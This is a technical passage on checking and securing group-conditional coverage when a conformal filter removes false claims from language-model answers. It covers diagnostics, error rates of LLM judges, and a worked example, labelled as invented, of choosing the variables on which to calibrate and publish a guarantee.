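Searching through so many slabs makes the twenty-group problem worse. Braun, Holzmüller and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Coverage Diagnostics for Conformal Prediction*, compared diagnostics on simulated numerical data with eight features, only one of which affected the noise. One set of prediction intervals did not account for that feature, so its coverage was uneven, and the other had exactly 90% coverage everywhere. The table gives results for 1,500 test points.

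| Diagnostic | Uneven coverage | Even coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest coverage in any k-means cluster | 86.8% | 88.1% |
| Average distance of clusters from the target | 1.6 points | 1.4 points |
| Worst-slab coverage | 74.0% | 79.0% |
| Distance estimated by a classifier | 9.1 points | −0.5 points |

Worst-slab coverage was 11 points below the target even when there were no real coverage failures. The clusters understated the failures and gave similar results whether or not coverage was uneven, because seven irrelevant features determined most of the distances between points. When coverage was uneven, its true average distance from the target was 9.8 points, and only the classifier's estimate was close to that.

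The classifier learns to predict from a prompt's features whether its output will meet the criterion. If coverage is the same everywhere, no classifier can do better on new prompts than the constant prediction 1−α. Braun and colleagues therefore train on four-fifths of the test data, score the predictions on the remaining fifth, and rotate until every prompt has had a turn. Their preferred measure is the average of

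sign(h(X) − (1−α)) × (Z − (1−α)),

where h(X) is the predicted coverage and Z is 1 for a covered prompt and 0 otherwise. Suppose the classifier predicts coverage below 90% for 200 prompts and above it for 800, and the actual rates are 80% and 92.5%. The measure is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2.5 = 4 points, an estimate of how far coverage typically is from the target. A poor classifier gives too low a value on average, so a result near zero may only mean that the classifier missed the pattern. A threshold that gives 88% coverage everywhere would also produce a positive value, which is another reason to check overall coverage separately.

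On eight real numerical datasets, gradient-boosted trees (many small decision trees added together) recovered about 69% of the largest deviation that any method found, while clusters recovered 34%. Braun and colleagues recommend LightGBM, a fast version, as the default. They didn't test language-model answers, but they suggest using text classifiers or applying the same methods to embeddings.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Prediction Assessment*, also predict coverage for each input, and separate undercoverage from overcoverage. They report the share of inputs that fall short and the average shortfall among them. Reporting both helps because the overall average shortfall is the same when 5% of prompts are 20 points short as when half are 2 points short. But their main index averages the distance between the predictions and the target, so errors in the predictions can raise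 it even when coverage is uniform. They prove that the index converges to the true value with enough data, but with a few hundred failures, the measure of Braun and colleagues is safer because it compares the predictions with actual outcomes.

A classifier's output may be hard to turn into a group that people can understand. A single decision tree is easier to read, because each branch gives a rule such as "responses over 300 words about people with fewer than 1,000 page views". *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* suggests growing a tree on one part of the data and testing the resulting groups on the rest. A tree handles combinations of a few conditions well, but it approximates gradual changes with abrupt steps, and adding a few prompts can change its rules.

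In *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features*, Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024) learn the groups and their thresholds together. The best threshold for a fixed group is the appropriate quantile of its conformity scores, and once the thresholds are fixed, each input belongs in the group whose threshold best suits similar inputs. The method alternates between small improvements to the thresholds and to a model that assigns inputs to groups. It therefore separates prompts that need different thresholds, whatever their topic, but it doesn't name the groups.

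Kiyani and colleagues' method learns the groups from the calibration data, so the exact guarantee of split conformal prediction doesn't apply. They instead prove a bound on the average squared coverage error. Adding groups reduces one part of the bound because it allows finer distinctions, but increases another because each group has less data. The bound helps explain this trade-off but is too loose for choosing a sample size. With 50,000 calibration points and 25 groups, it exceeds 1, although the error can't exceed 0.81 at a 90% target. A team can restore the exact guarantee by learning the groups on the discovery set and then calibrating each group separately on the calibration set.

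### Confirming what a search finds

A search picks out regions partly because their coverage was low by chance in the data it used. If the worst of the twenty meaningless groups has coverage of 82% on one sample, its expected coverage on the next is 90%. Even when a region has a real coverage failure, the search tends to overstate it, so the search's estimate shouldn't be used to predict how much a new threshold will help.

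The team should therefore write down the region's definition and measure its coverage on prompts that the search didn't use. *Classification with Valid and Adaptive Coverage* (2020) does this for slabs. It finds the worst slab on part of the test data, for example 25%, and measures that slab's coverage on the rest. If true coverage is 90% everywhere, the second measurement averages 90% however many slabs the search tried. Testing only one region also requires no correction for multiple groups, which recovers some of the statistical power lost by splitting the data. Passing this check doesn't prove that coverage is even, because the search may have missed a region where coverage is low.

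Braun and colleagues use cross-validation, which keeps the classifier from being scored on its own training data. If a team tries thirty feature lists and reports the one with the largest result, that selection can still inflate the result, so the team also needs to confirm it on prompts it hasn't used.

### Added value over other variables

A variable can pass all these tests and still be redundant, as topic would be if it were only a stand-in for popularity. A simple way to check is to shuffle the topic labels within each popularity band. If coverage within the bands differs no more between the real topics than between the shuffled ones, there is no evidence that topic adds anything beyond popularity.

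With several variables, crossing them soon leaves too few prompts in each cell. The team can instead train two classifiers to predict coverage, one with the candidate variable and one without it, and compare their errors on held-out prompts. Suppose coverage is 84% for obscure subjects and 96% for well-known ones, with half the prompts in each group. The average squared distance from 90% is 0.06², or 0.0036. If topic divides the obscure subjects equally into some with 78% coverage and some with 90%, a classifier that knows both variables can detect a distance of

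0.25 × 0.12² + 0.25 × 0² + 0.5 × 0.06² = 0.0054.

Topic adds 0.0018 after allowing for popularity. Both figures need intervals, since the difference between them may be small.

A variable can seem unnecessary because the classifier still has a closely related one. Removing either page views or the Wikidata count may make no difference, but removing both could make the predictions much worse. The team should therefore drop one variable and repeat the comparison before dropping another.

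The last check is to rerun the candidate's group test with a trial threshold that depends on the variables already chosen, since the new threshold may have closed the coverage gap or opened another.

### Groups the method was not calibrated for

A method that sets a separate threshold for each group will usually do well when tested on coverage in those same groups. The TriviaQA comparison had this weakness because its test groups came from one of the competing feature maps. Liu and Wu's 77 groups also all come from the features their group methods used. Such results confirm that the calibration works, but they don't show whether coverage also holds in groups defined by other variables.

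The team can leave some reasonable groupings out of the calibration and use them only for testing. If the threshold depends on page views, for example, the team could check coverage by topic, response length and question type. If coverage also becomes more even across these groups, page views probably capture a common cause of failure. If it becomes less even, the new threshold has moved failures from one set of prompts to another. This may have happened with the medical intents in Noh and colleagues' test of a threshold based on length and confidence.

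Kiyani and colleagues ran a simulation of this kind with ten yes-or-no features that defined twenty overlapping groups. They gave an competing method the groups for nine of the features and gave their own method none. Their method matched the competing method's coverage in the eighteen groups the latter had been given and did better in the other two. So calibrating on many groups may not protect a group missing from the list. But the comparison favored their method, because the missing feature had the largest effect on the noise. Their learned method also had 50,000 calibration points, and most teams have far fewer judged answers.

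### Judges with different error rates

Every test so far assumes that the judge is equally accurate in all groups. If it isn't, the judge's errors alone can produce a coverage gap. Held-out data, random partitions and repetition won't expose such a gap as false, because the judge makes the same kinds of error each time.

Let c be true coverage, a the share of good outputs that the judge accepts, and b the share of bad outputs that it wrongly accepts. The reported coverage is

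r = a × c + b × (1 − c).

Suppose true coverage is 90% in both English and Welsh. In English, the judge rejects 1% of good outputs and accepts 5% of bad ones, so measured coverage is 0.99 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 89.6%. In Welsh, it rejects 10% of good outputs and accepts 10% of bad ones, so measured coverage is 0.90 × 0.90 + 0.10 × 0.10 = 82%. The 7.6-point gap would lead the team to set an unnecessarily strict threshold for Welsh.

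A lenient judge can hide a real gap in coverage. If true coverage in Welsh were 80% and the judge accepted 99% of good outputs and half of the bad ones, measured coverage would be 89.2%, almost the same as in English.

These rates must refer to whole outputs, but judges of long answers usually assess one claim at a time. The longer the answer, the more likely the judge is to wrongly reject at least one claim, just as the answer is more likely to contain a false one. If a judge rejects each true claim with an independent probability of 1%, it will reject about a quarter of flawless answers with thirty claims. Response length could then appear to predict poor coverage when it only predicts the judge's mistakes.

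#### Evidence on judges by language and topic

Judges seem to be less reliable in some languages. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) cites a test by Fu and Liu of five judges in 25 languages. Agreement averaged about 0.3 on Fleiss' kappa (0 is chance level, 1 is perfect) and was lower for languages with little training text. In *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026), three judges usually agreed with people more than 85% of the time on whether a response complied with or refused a request for misinformation, but agreement was notably lower and more variable in Igbo.

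*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that three language-model judges were 7 to 11 points less accurate on non-English items. There were only 36 non-English items, so each judge's accuracy on them had a standard error of at least 6.9 points. The gap is therefore only suggestive, even though all three judges showed it. The formula needs separate error rates for good and bad filtered answers, and none of these results provides them.

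Reference texts can also cause differences between languages. *Multi-FAct* (2024) found that an automatic method for scoring the factuality of biographies made larger errors when the Wikipedia article used as the reference was shorter, as non-English articles often are. *Multilingual Hallucination Gaps in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the same type of scoring sometimes gives less than 100% even when the generated text is used as its own reference. A team could use this as an easy check in each language, since any rejection by the judge would be a mistake. The check doesn't measure how often the judge accepts false claims.

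There is less evidence on grouping by topic. The closest is *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), in which a judge decided whether recommended products and films existed in a catalogue. The judge's error rates differed between catalogues.

Errors in the calibration labels affect the filter as well as the test. In *Calibration Is Not Verification* (2026), the automatic labels missed about one unsupported claim in three, so true coverage may be lower than reported. Random errors in both directions can make the filter too strict. *IntroConformal* (2026) flipped 5% of the claim labels in a test with image descriptions. The true error rate fell from 5.4% to 1.2%, but the abstention rate rose from 25% to 54%. If each group has its own threshold, a group with a noisier judge could therefore lose much more text than the others while its reported coverage still met the target.

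#### A human-checked sample in each group

The remedy is to have people check a random sample of final outputs in each group, estimate a and b there, and solve the formula for true coverage:

c = (r − b) / (a − b).

For the Welsh example, (0.82 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.90. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives an interval that allows for uncertainty in the judge's error rates.

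Correcting one group's figure with another group's rates can leave the judge's error uncorrected. With the English rates, the corrected Welsh figure would be (0.82 − 0.05)/(0.99 − 0.05), which is still about 82%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) shows that the bias from mismatched rates grows as a − b shrinks, so sharing rates is riskiest with weak judges. If a judge accepts everything, a and b are equal and the formula divides by zero. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a similar case in which a judge flagged no defects, leaving nothing to correct.

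The correction can also be unreliable when the human-checked sample is very small. In the catalogue study, one group had only three human-confirmed examples of items missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero. Even with a moderate sample, the correction can be less precise than using the human judgements alone. Suppose people check 200 Welsh outputs and the judge labels another 1,000. With the 10% error rates, the corrected estimate has a standard error of about 3.1 points, compared with 2.1 points for the share of good outputs among the 200. With the judge's English error rates, the corrected estimate's standard error would be about 1.4 points, so the correction would be worth using. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) works out the conditions under which a judge's additional labels make a test more powerful than direct human evaluation.

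The people checking a group should be able to read its language and know its subject, and they shouldn't see the judge's verdict before making their own. The sample must also include outputs that the judge accepted, because checking only rejected outputs can reveal good ones that were wrongly rejected but not false claims that the judge accepted.

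## Selecting a final set of variables: a worked example

A team that has tested its candidate variables still has to decide which of them the guarantee will depend on. The invented example below follows one team from its candidates to a published guarantee.

A reference service answers questions about people, places, works and diseases, and a filter deletes low-confidence claims. The team wants 90% of the filtered answers to contain no false claim. It randomly splits its 6,000 judged prompts into 2,000 for discovery, 3,000 for calibration and 1,000 for a final audit. It then divides the discovery set into a search half and a test half.

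On the search half, the team sets one trial threshold for all prompts and trains a small model to predict difficulty from the question's text. It also sets page-view cutoffs that split the prompts into thirds by subject popularity. Within each third, the team labels a prompt hard if its predicted difficulty is above the median. The table shows coverage on the test half.

| Popularity of the subject | Easy | Hard | Both |
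|---|---|---|---|
| High | 97% | 95% | 96% |
| Middle | 94% | 90% | 92% |
| Low ("rare") | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| All | 93.3% | 86.7% | 90% |

The main failure is in prompts that are both rare and hard, although popularity looks like the better single variable, with a gap of 14 points between the top and bottom thirds against 6.7 points between easy and hard prompts. Hard prompts about better-known subjects average 92.5%, which is above the target, and easy prompts about rare subjects are only a point below it. Rare and hard prompts are a sixth of the total but produce 42% of the failures. Each of the six cells has about 167 test prompts. Among six random groups of that size, the lowest coverage would typically be about 87%, so chance is very unlikely to explain the 75% coverage for rare and hard prompts.

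### A topic label that adds nothing

The team's third candidate is topic. A quarter of the questions are about sport, and their coverage is 86.8%, against 91.1% for the rest. But 60% of the sport questions concern rare subjects, mostly little-known players, while 20% fall in each of the other two thirds. If topic made no difference within the thirds, coverage on sport would be

0.2 × 96% + 0.2 × 92% + 0.6 × 82% = 86.8%,

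which is the measured figure. Within each third, coverage on sport is the same as on other topics, so the team drops the label.

The evidence for dropping the sport label is reasonable but not conclusive. With 250 sport questions in the test half, the average gap within the thirds has a 95% interval of about 5 points either way, so a gap of 3 points could still exist. The team keeps the label in its data so it can check again on the audit set.

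### Two groups and their overlap

A natural next step is to put three functions in the class F: a constant, an indicator for rare prompts and an indicator for hard prompts. This guarantees 90% coverage on all prompts together, on rare prompts and on hard prompts, but not on prompts that are both rare and hard.

Half of the rare prompts are hard, and a third of the hard prompts are rare. The guarantees for the two groups therefore require

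½ × (rare and hard) + ½ × (rare and easy) = 90%

⅓ × (rare and hard) + ⅔ × (other hard) = 90%,

where each bracket stands for coverage on those prompts. Two equations can't fix three unknowns. Coverage on the rare and hard prompts could be as low as 80%, if it were 100% on the rare and easy ones and 95% on the other hard ones.

Suppose the team refits the threshold on the search half with these indicators and gets the coverage in the third column below. The last column shows the coverage guaranteed by the theory, apart from a small excess, if the team also adds an indicator for prompts that are both rare and hard.

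| Prompts | One threshold | "Rare" and "hard" | With the overlap added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare and hard | 75% | 84% | 90% |
| Rare and easy | 89% | 96% | 90% |
| Other hard | 92.5% | 93% | 90% |
| Other easy | 95.5% | 87% | 90% |

With separate indicators, "hard" adds the same amount to the threshold whether or not the subject is rare. This amount is too small for the rare prompts, where many false claims have very high confidence, and too large for the others. The overlap indicator adds a further amount only for prompts that are both rare and hard.

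If the team leaves out the overlap, coverage on rare prompts also depends on what share of them are hard. If that share rose from a half to three quarters, coverage would fall from 90% to 87%.

Overlaps are not always this much worse than the groups that form them. In the biographies that Liu and Wu tested with Mistral, a threshold without group terms had a coverage error of about 8.0 points for little-documented North Americans, compared with 6.6 points for all little-documented people. A team should therefore measure the coverage error for an overlap before adding that overlap to its variables.

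### Overlapping indicators or a full partition

A constant, two indicators and their overlap give four separate thresholds, one for each row of the table above. The middle third of popularity is still a problem because it shares its thresholds with the top third. Coverage across these two thirds was above 90%, so the filter becomes more lenient until their average falls to 90%. If failures remain twice as common in the middle third as in the top third, coverage will be 93.3% in the top third and 86.7% in the middle third, down from 92% before the team made any changes.

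Using all six cells of the original table avoids this. Each cell has about 500 calibration prompts, and the team can run split conformal prediction separately in each. The guarantees for rare prompts, hard prompts and all prompts then follow, because each of these groups is made up of whole cells.

A full partition becomes impractical as variables accumulate. Aldirawi and Guo (2026), in *Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control*, note that m overlapping groups can produce up to 2^m cells. *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) simulates every combination of four overlapping groups, or up to 16 cells. With the ten yes-or-no features in *Length Optimization in Conformal Prediction* (2024), a full partition would have 1,024 cells, leaving fewer than three calibration prompts per cell on average in this example. That paper instead uses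 20 overlapping groups, one for each value of each feature. Two methods brought coverage close to the target in all 20 groups, and one of them produced intervals about as long as those from split conformal prediction. The data were simulated and numerical, and the results are for the 20 groups, not their overlaps.

If this team partitioned on three more yes-or-no variables, its six cells would become 48, with an average of 62 calibration prompts each. Including the same three variables as overlapping indicators would add only three functions to the class. A sensible compromise is to partition on the variables whose combination matters, here popularity and difficulty, and to add any others as overlapping groups.

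A list of overlapping groups should also include the group of all prompts. Aldirawi and Guo point out that guarantees for the other groups generally don't imply an overall guarantee. In this example, a class with only the "rare" and "hard" indicators would give every easy question about a better-known subject a threshold of zero, so the filter would publish those answers unchanged.

### What conditioning costs

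Each group needs its own calibration prompts, and the minimum of nine for a 90% target also applies beyond split conformal prediction. Suppose a group has only eight, all with answers free of false claims. Exactly one of the nine answers, counting the new one, could be bad, with each equally likely to be the bad one. The chance that it is the new one is 1/9, or 11%, which exceeds the permitted 10%. Aldirawi and Guo use this argument to prove that a deterministic rule that uses only the group's own data must then use the strictest threshold. Their proof doesn't apply to methods that pool data from several groups.

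Nine prompts are enough for a finite threshold, but its true coverage varies widely across calibration sets. The standard deviation is 9 percentage points, and coverage is below 80% about 13% of the time. Reducing the standard deviation to 2 points takes about 225 prompts, which is a reasonable minimum for a group whose coverage the team wants to publish.

Rounding also raises coverage above the target in small groups. With 18 calibration prompts and a 90% target, the threshold is the largest of the 18 scores, and average coverage is 18/19, or 94.7%, so the filter deletes more than the target requires.

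The other cost is the text that the filter deletes. Suppose the six thresholds change retention as follows.

| Prompts | Claims kept, one threshold | Claims kept, six thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| High popularity, easy | 70% | 82% |
| High popularity, hard | 62% | 70% |
| Middle popularity, easy | 64% | 70% |
| Middle popularity, hard | 55% | 55% |
| Rare, easy | 54% | 52% |
| Rare, hard | 43% | 25% |
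| Average | 58% | 59% |

The average barely changes, but users who ask hard questions about rare subjects lose much of their answers. The biography experiments suggest that this pattern is realistic. Cherian and colleagues also kept fewer claims about rare subjects, and Liu and Wu found that adding group terms made very little difference to the average number of claims kept. A service that returns answer sets would instead give longer lists for the rare and hard questions.

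If 25% is too little text to be useful, the team can lower the guarantee for that cell to, say, 80% and publish that figure, or look for a better confidence score. Removing the conditioning variable would restore the text, but a quarter of those answers would again contain a false claim.

### How many variables to keep

No formula gives the right number of variables, but the limit that Gibbs and colleagues prove on excess coverage loosens quickly as groups are added and get smaller. With seven groups and 3,000 calibration prompts, the limit is 1.4 points for a group that makes up a sixth of the prompts. With 40 groups and the same number of prompts, it is 67 points for a group that makes up 2%. Coverage can exceed 90% by only 10 points, so a 67-point limit is uninformative.

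Fitting a quantile regression once, without the new prompt, is simpler but can give too little coverage. In a simulation by Gibbs and colleagues, coverage could fall far below the target when the class contained many indicators, even with calibration sets most people would consider large.

A bound in *A Few Observations on Sample-Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction* (2025) concerns coverage with the one calibration set a team actually has. For d groups and n calibration prompts, the main part of the possible shortfall in a group is

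(4 / the group's share of prompts) × √((d/n) × log(n/d)).

For the six cells in this example, the bound is above 100%, so it is far too loose to serve as a guarantee. It still shows the effect of using more cells. Splitting every cell in two doubles d and halves each share, which makes the bound about 2.7 times as large.

Cherian and colleagues add that a larger class can slow the computation and reduce retention. A practical rule is to add variables one at a time until no remaining candidate shows a shortfall that matters under the latest threshold. This team set its limit for the shortfall at 3 points before looking at the data. With the six thresholds, sport questions have 90% coverage on the test half, and no other candidate group is more than 2 points below the target.

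### A label kept for other reasons

The team adds a medical indicator to the six cells because several hospitals use the service and their contracts require a coverage figure for medical questions. A guarantee for "hard questions about subjects with few page views" would be no use to them. Medical questions make up 12% of the prompts, and their coverage under a single threshold is 91%, which is what their mix of popularity and difficulty would predict. On statistical grounds alone, the team could therefore drop the medical label as readily as the sport label.

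Medical coverage would probably be close to 90% without the indicator, but the team needs the indicator to guarantee it. The guarantee holds even if medical questions later turn out to differ from others in the same cell, provided the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration ones. Adding the indicator has little downside, since the medical group has 360 calibration prompts and its fitted contribution to the threshold should be close to zero. However, because the medical group overlaps the cells, the team now has to fit all seven contributions jointly.

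Gibbs and colleagues make a similar choice in an experiment that predicts violent crime rates in American communities. They suppose that the practitioner is mainly worried about unequal coverage across communities with different racial make-ups, not about age, unemployment or income. They require exact coverage when communities are weighted by the share of residents in each of four racial groups. For the remaining features, they use a flexible function with a penalty, which allows some error. Their estimates show undercoverage in older communities and overcoverage in those with high incomes. The method worked as specified, but a practitioner concerned about age or income would have reason to reject that result.

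The same experiment shows why the indicator has to match the wording of the promise. Weighting by the share of Black residents does not guarantee coverage in the tenth of communities where that share is highest. Measured coverage there was better than with a single threshold, but guaranteeing coverage would require an indicator for that tenth. Likewise, if a hospital's contract guarantees coverage for "questions about medicines", an indicator for all medical questions isn't enough.

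The medical guarantee doesn't extend to the questions that are medical, rare and hard. If these make up 1% of all prompts, the calibration set contains only about 30 of them, so coverage under a separate threshold would have a standard deviation of about 5 points. The team decides to collect more judged questions about rare diseases and, until it has them, to state that the guarantee does not cover rare, hard medical questions as a group.

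### The record to publish

The team fits the final threshold on the 3,000 calibration prompts and then opens the audit set for the first time.

| Group | Calibration prompts | Covered in the audit | Coverage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High popularity, easy | 503 | 153 of 168 | 91% | 86–95% |
| High popularity, hard | 497 | 148 of 165 | 90% | 84–93% |
| Middle popularity, easy | 495 | 152 of 167 | 91% | 86–94% |
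| Middle popularity, hard | 505 | 147 of 166 | 89% | 83–93% |
| Rare, easy | 508 | 155 of 170 | 91% | 86–95% |
| Rare, hard | 492 | 143 of 164 | 87% | 81–91% |
| Medical | 360 | 109 of 120 | 91% | 84–95% |
| All prompts | 3,000 | 898 of 1,000 | 90% | 88–92% |

The lowest figure, 87%, is no reason to change the variables. Even if the method worked perfectly, chance in the calibration and the audit would typically put the lowest of six cells of this size at about 87%. If the figure had been 78%, the team would have had to look for the cause and then audit the revised threshold on new prompts, since it would have used the old ones to make the revision. Gibbs and colleagues accept small adjustments after looking at estimated coverage, as long as the user doesn't repeat them so often that the threshold overfits, but a team that publishes a guarantee is safer with fresh data.

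The guarantee itself could read:

> For questions like those we received from March to May, our filter is designed so that at least 90% of answers contain no claim that our reviewers would judge false. The 90% figure applies to all questions together, to each of the six groups listed below, and to questions that our classifier labels medical. It is an average over many questions and over possible calibration sets. It does not apply separately to smaller groups, such as medical questions about rare subjects.

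The accompanying record should let someone else assign a new prompt to the same groups. For popularity, it should include the source and dates of the page views, the version of the entity-linking software, and the two boundaries between the thirds. For difficulty, it should include the saved predictor and its three cut-offs, one for each third. It should also specify the language model, its instructions and sampling settings, the confidence score, and the medical classifier.

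The team should publish how it split the 6,000 prompts, when it collected them, how it removed near-duplicates and who judged the answers. It should list the rejected variables with their results, so a later team knows that sport was tested and how precisely. It should also record why it included each variable. Otherwise, someone may later remove the medical label because it has no effect on measured coverage.

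Retention and the share of answers that the filter leaves empty should appear beside coverage for every group, because empty answers count as covered.

Finally, the record should name the events that require a new choice of variables:

- **A new language model.** The team needs new judgements, a retrained difficulty predictor and a new test of the groups.
- **Retrieval.** If the service starts giving the model documents to answer from, the team should test the number of relevant passages against page views.
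- **Changed traffic.** A different mix of the six cells does no harm if the questions within each cell stay the same. Harder questions within a cell can lower its coverage, as they did in the shift that Noh and colleagues tested. Resampling the calibration data can repair this at a price: at a 90% target, it brought coverage to at least 89% in all three risk groups, but retention in two of them fell from 57% and 55% to 35% and 27%.

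Changes in traffic are the hardest of these events to notice, because nobody at the service decides to make them. The team can judge a fresh sample of 200 rare and hard prompts every few months. Measured coverage of 85% or lower would be a good reason to reconsider the choice, because it would occur less than 2% of the time if true coverage were still exactly 90%.
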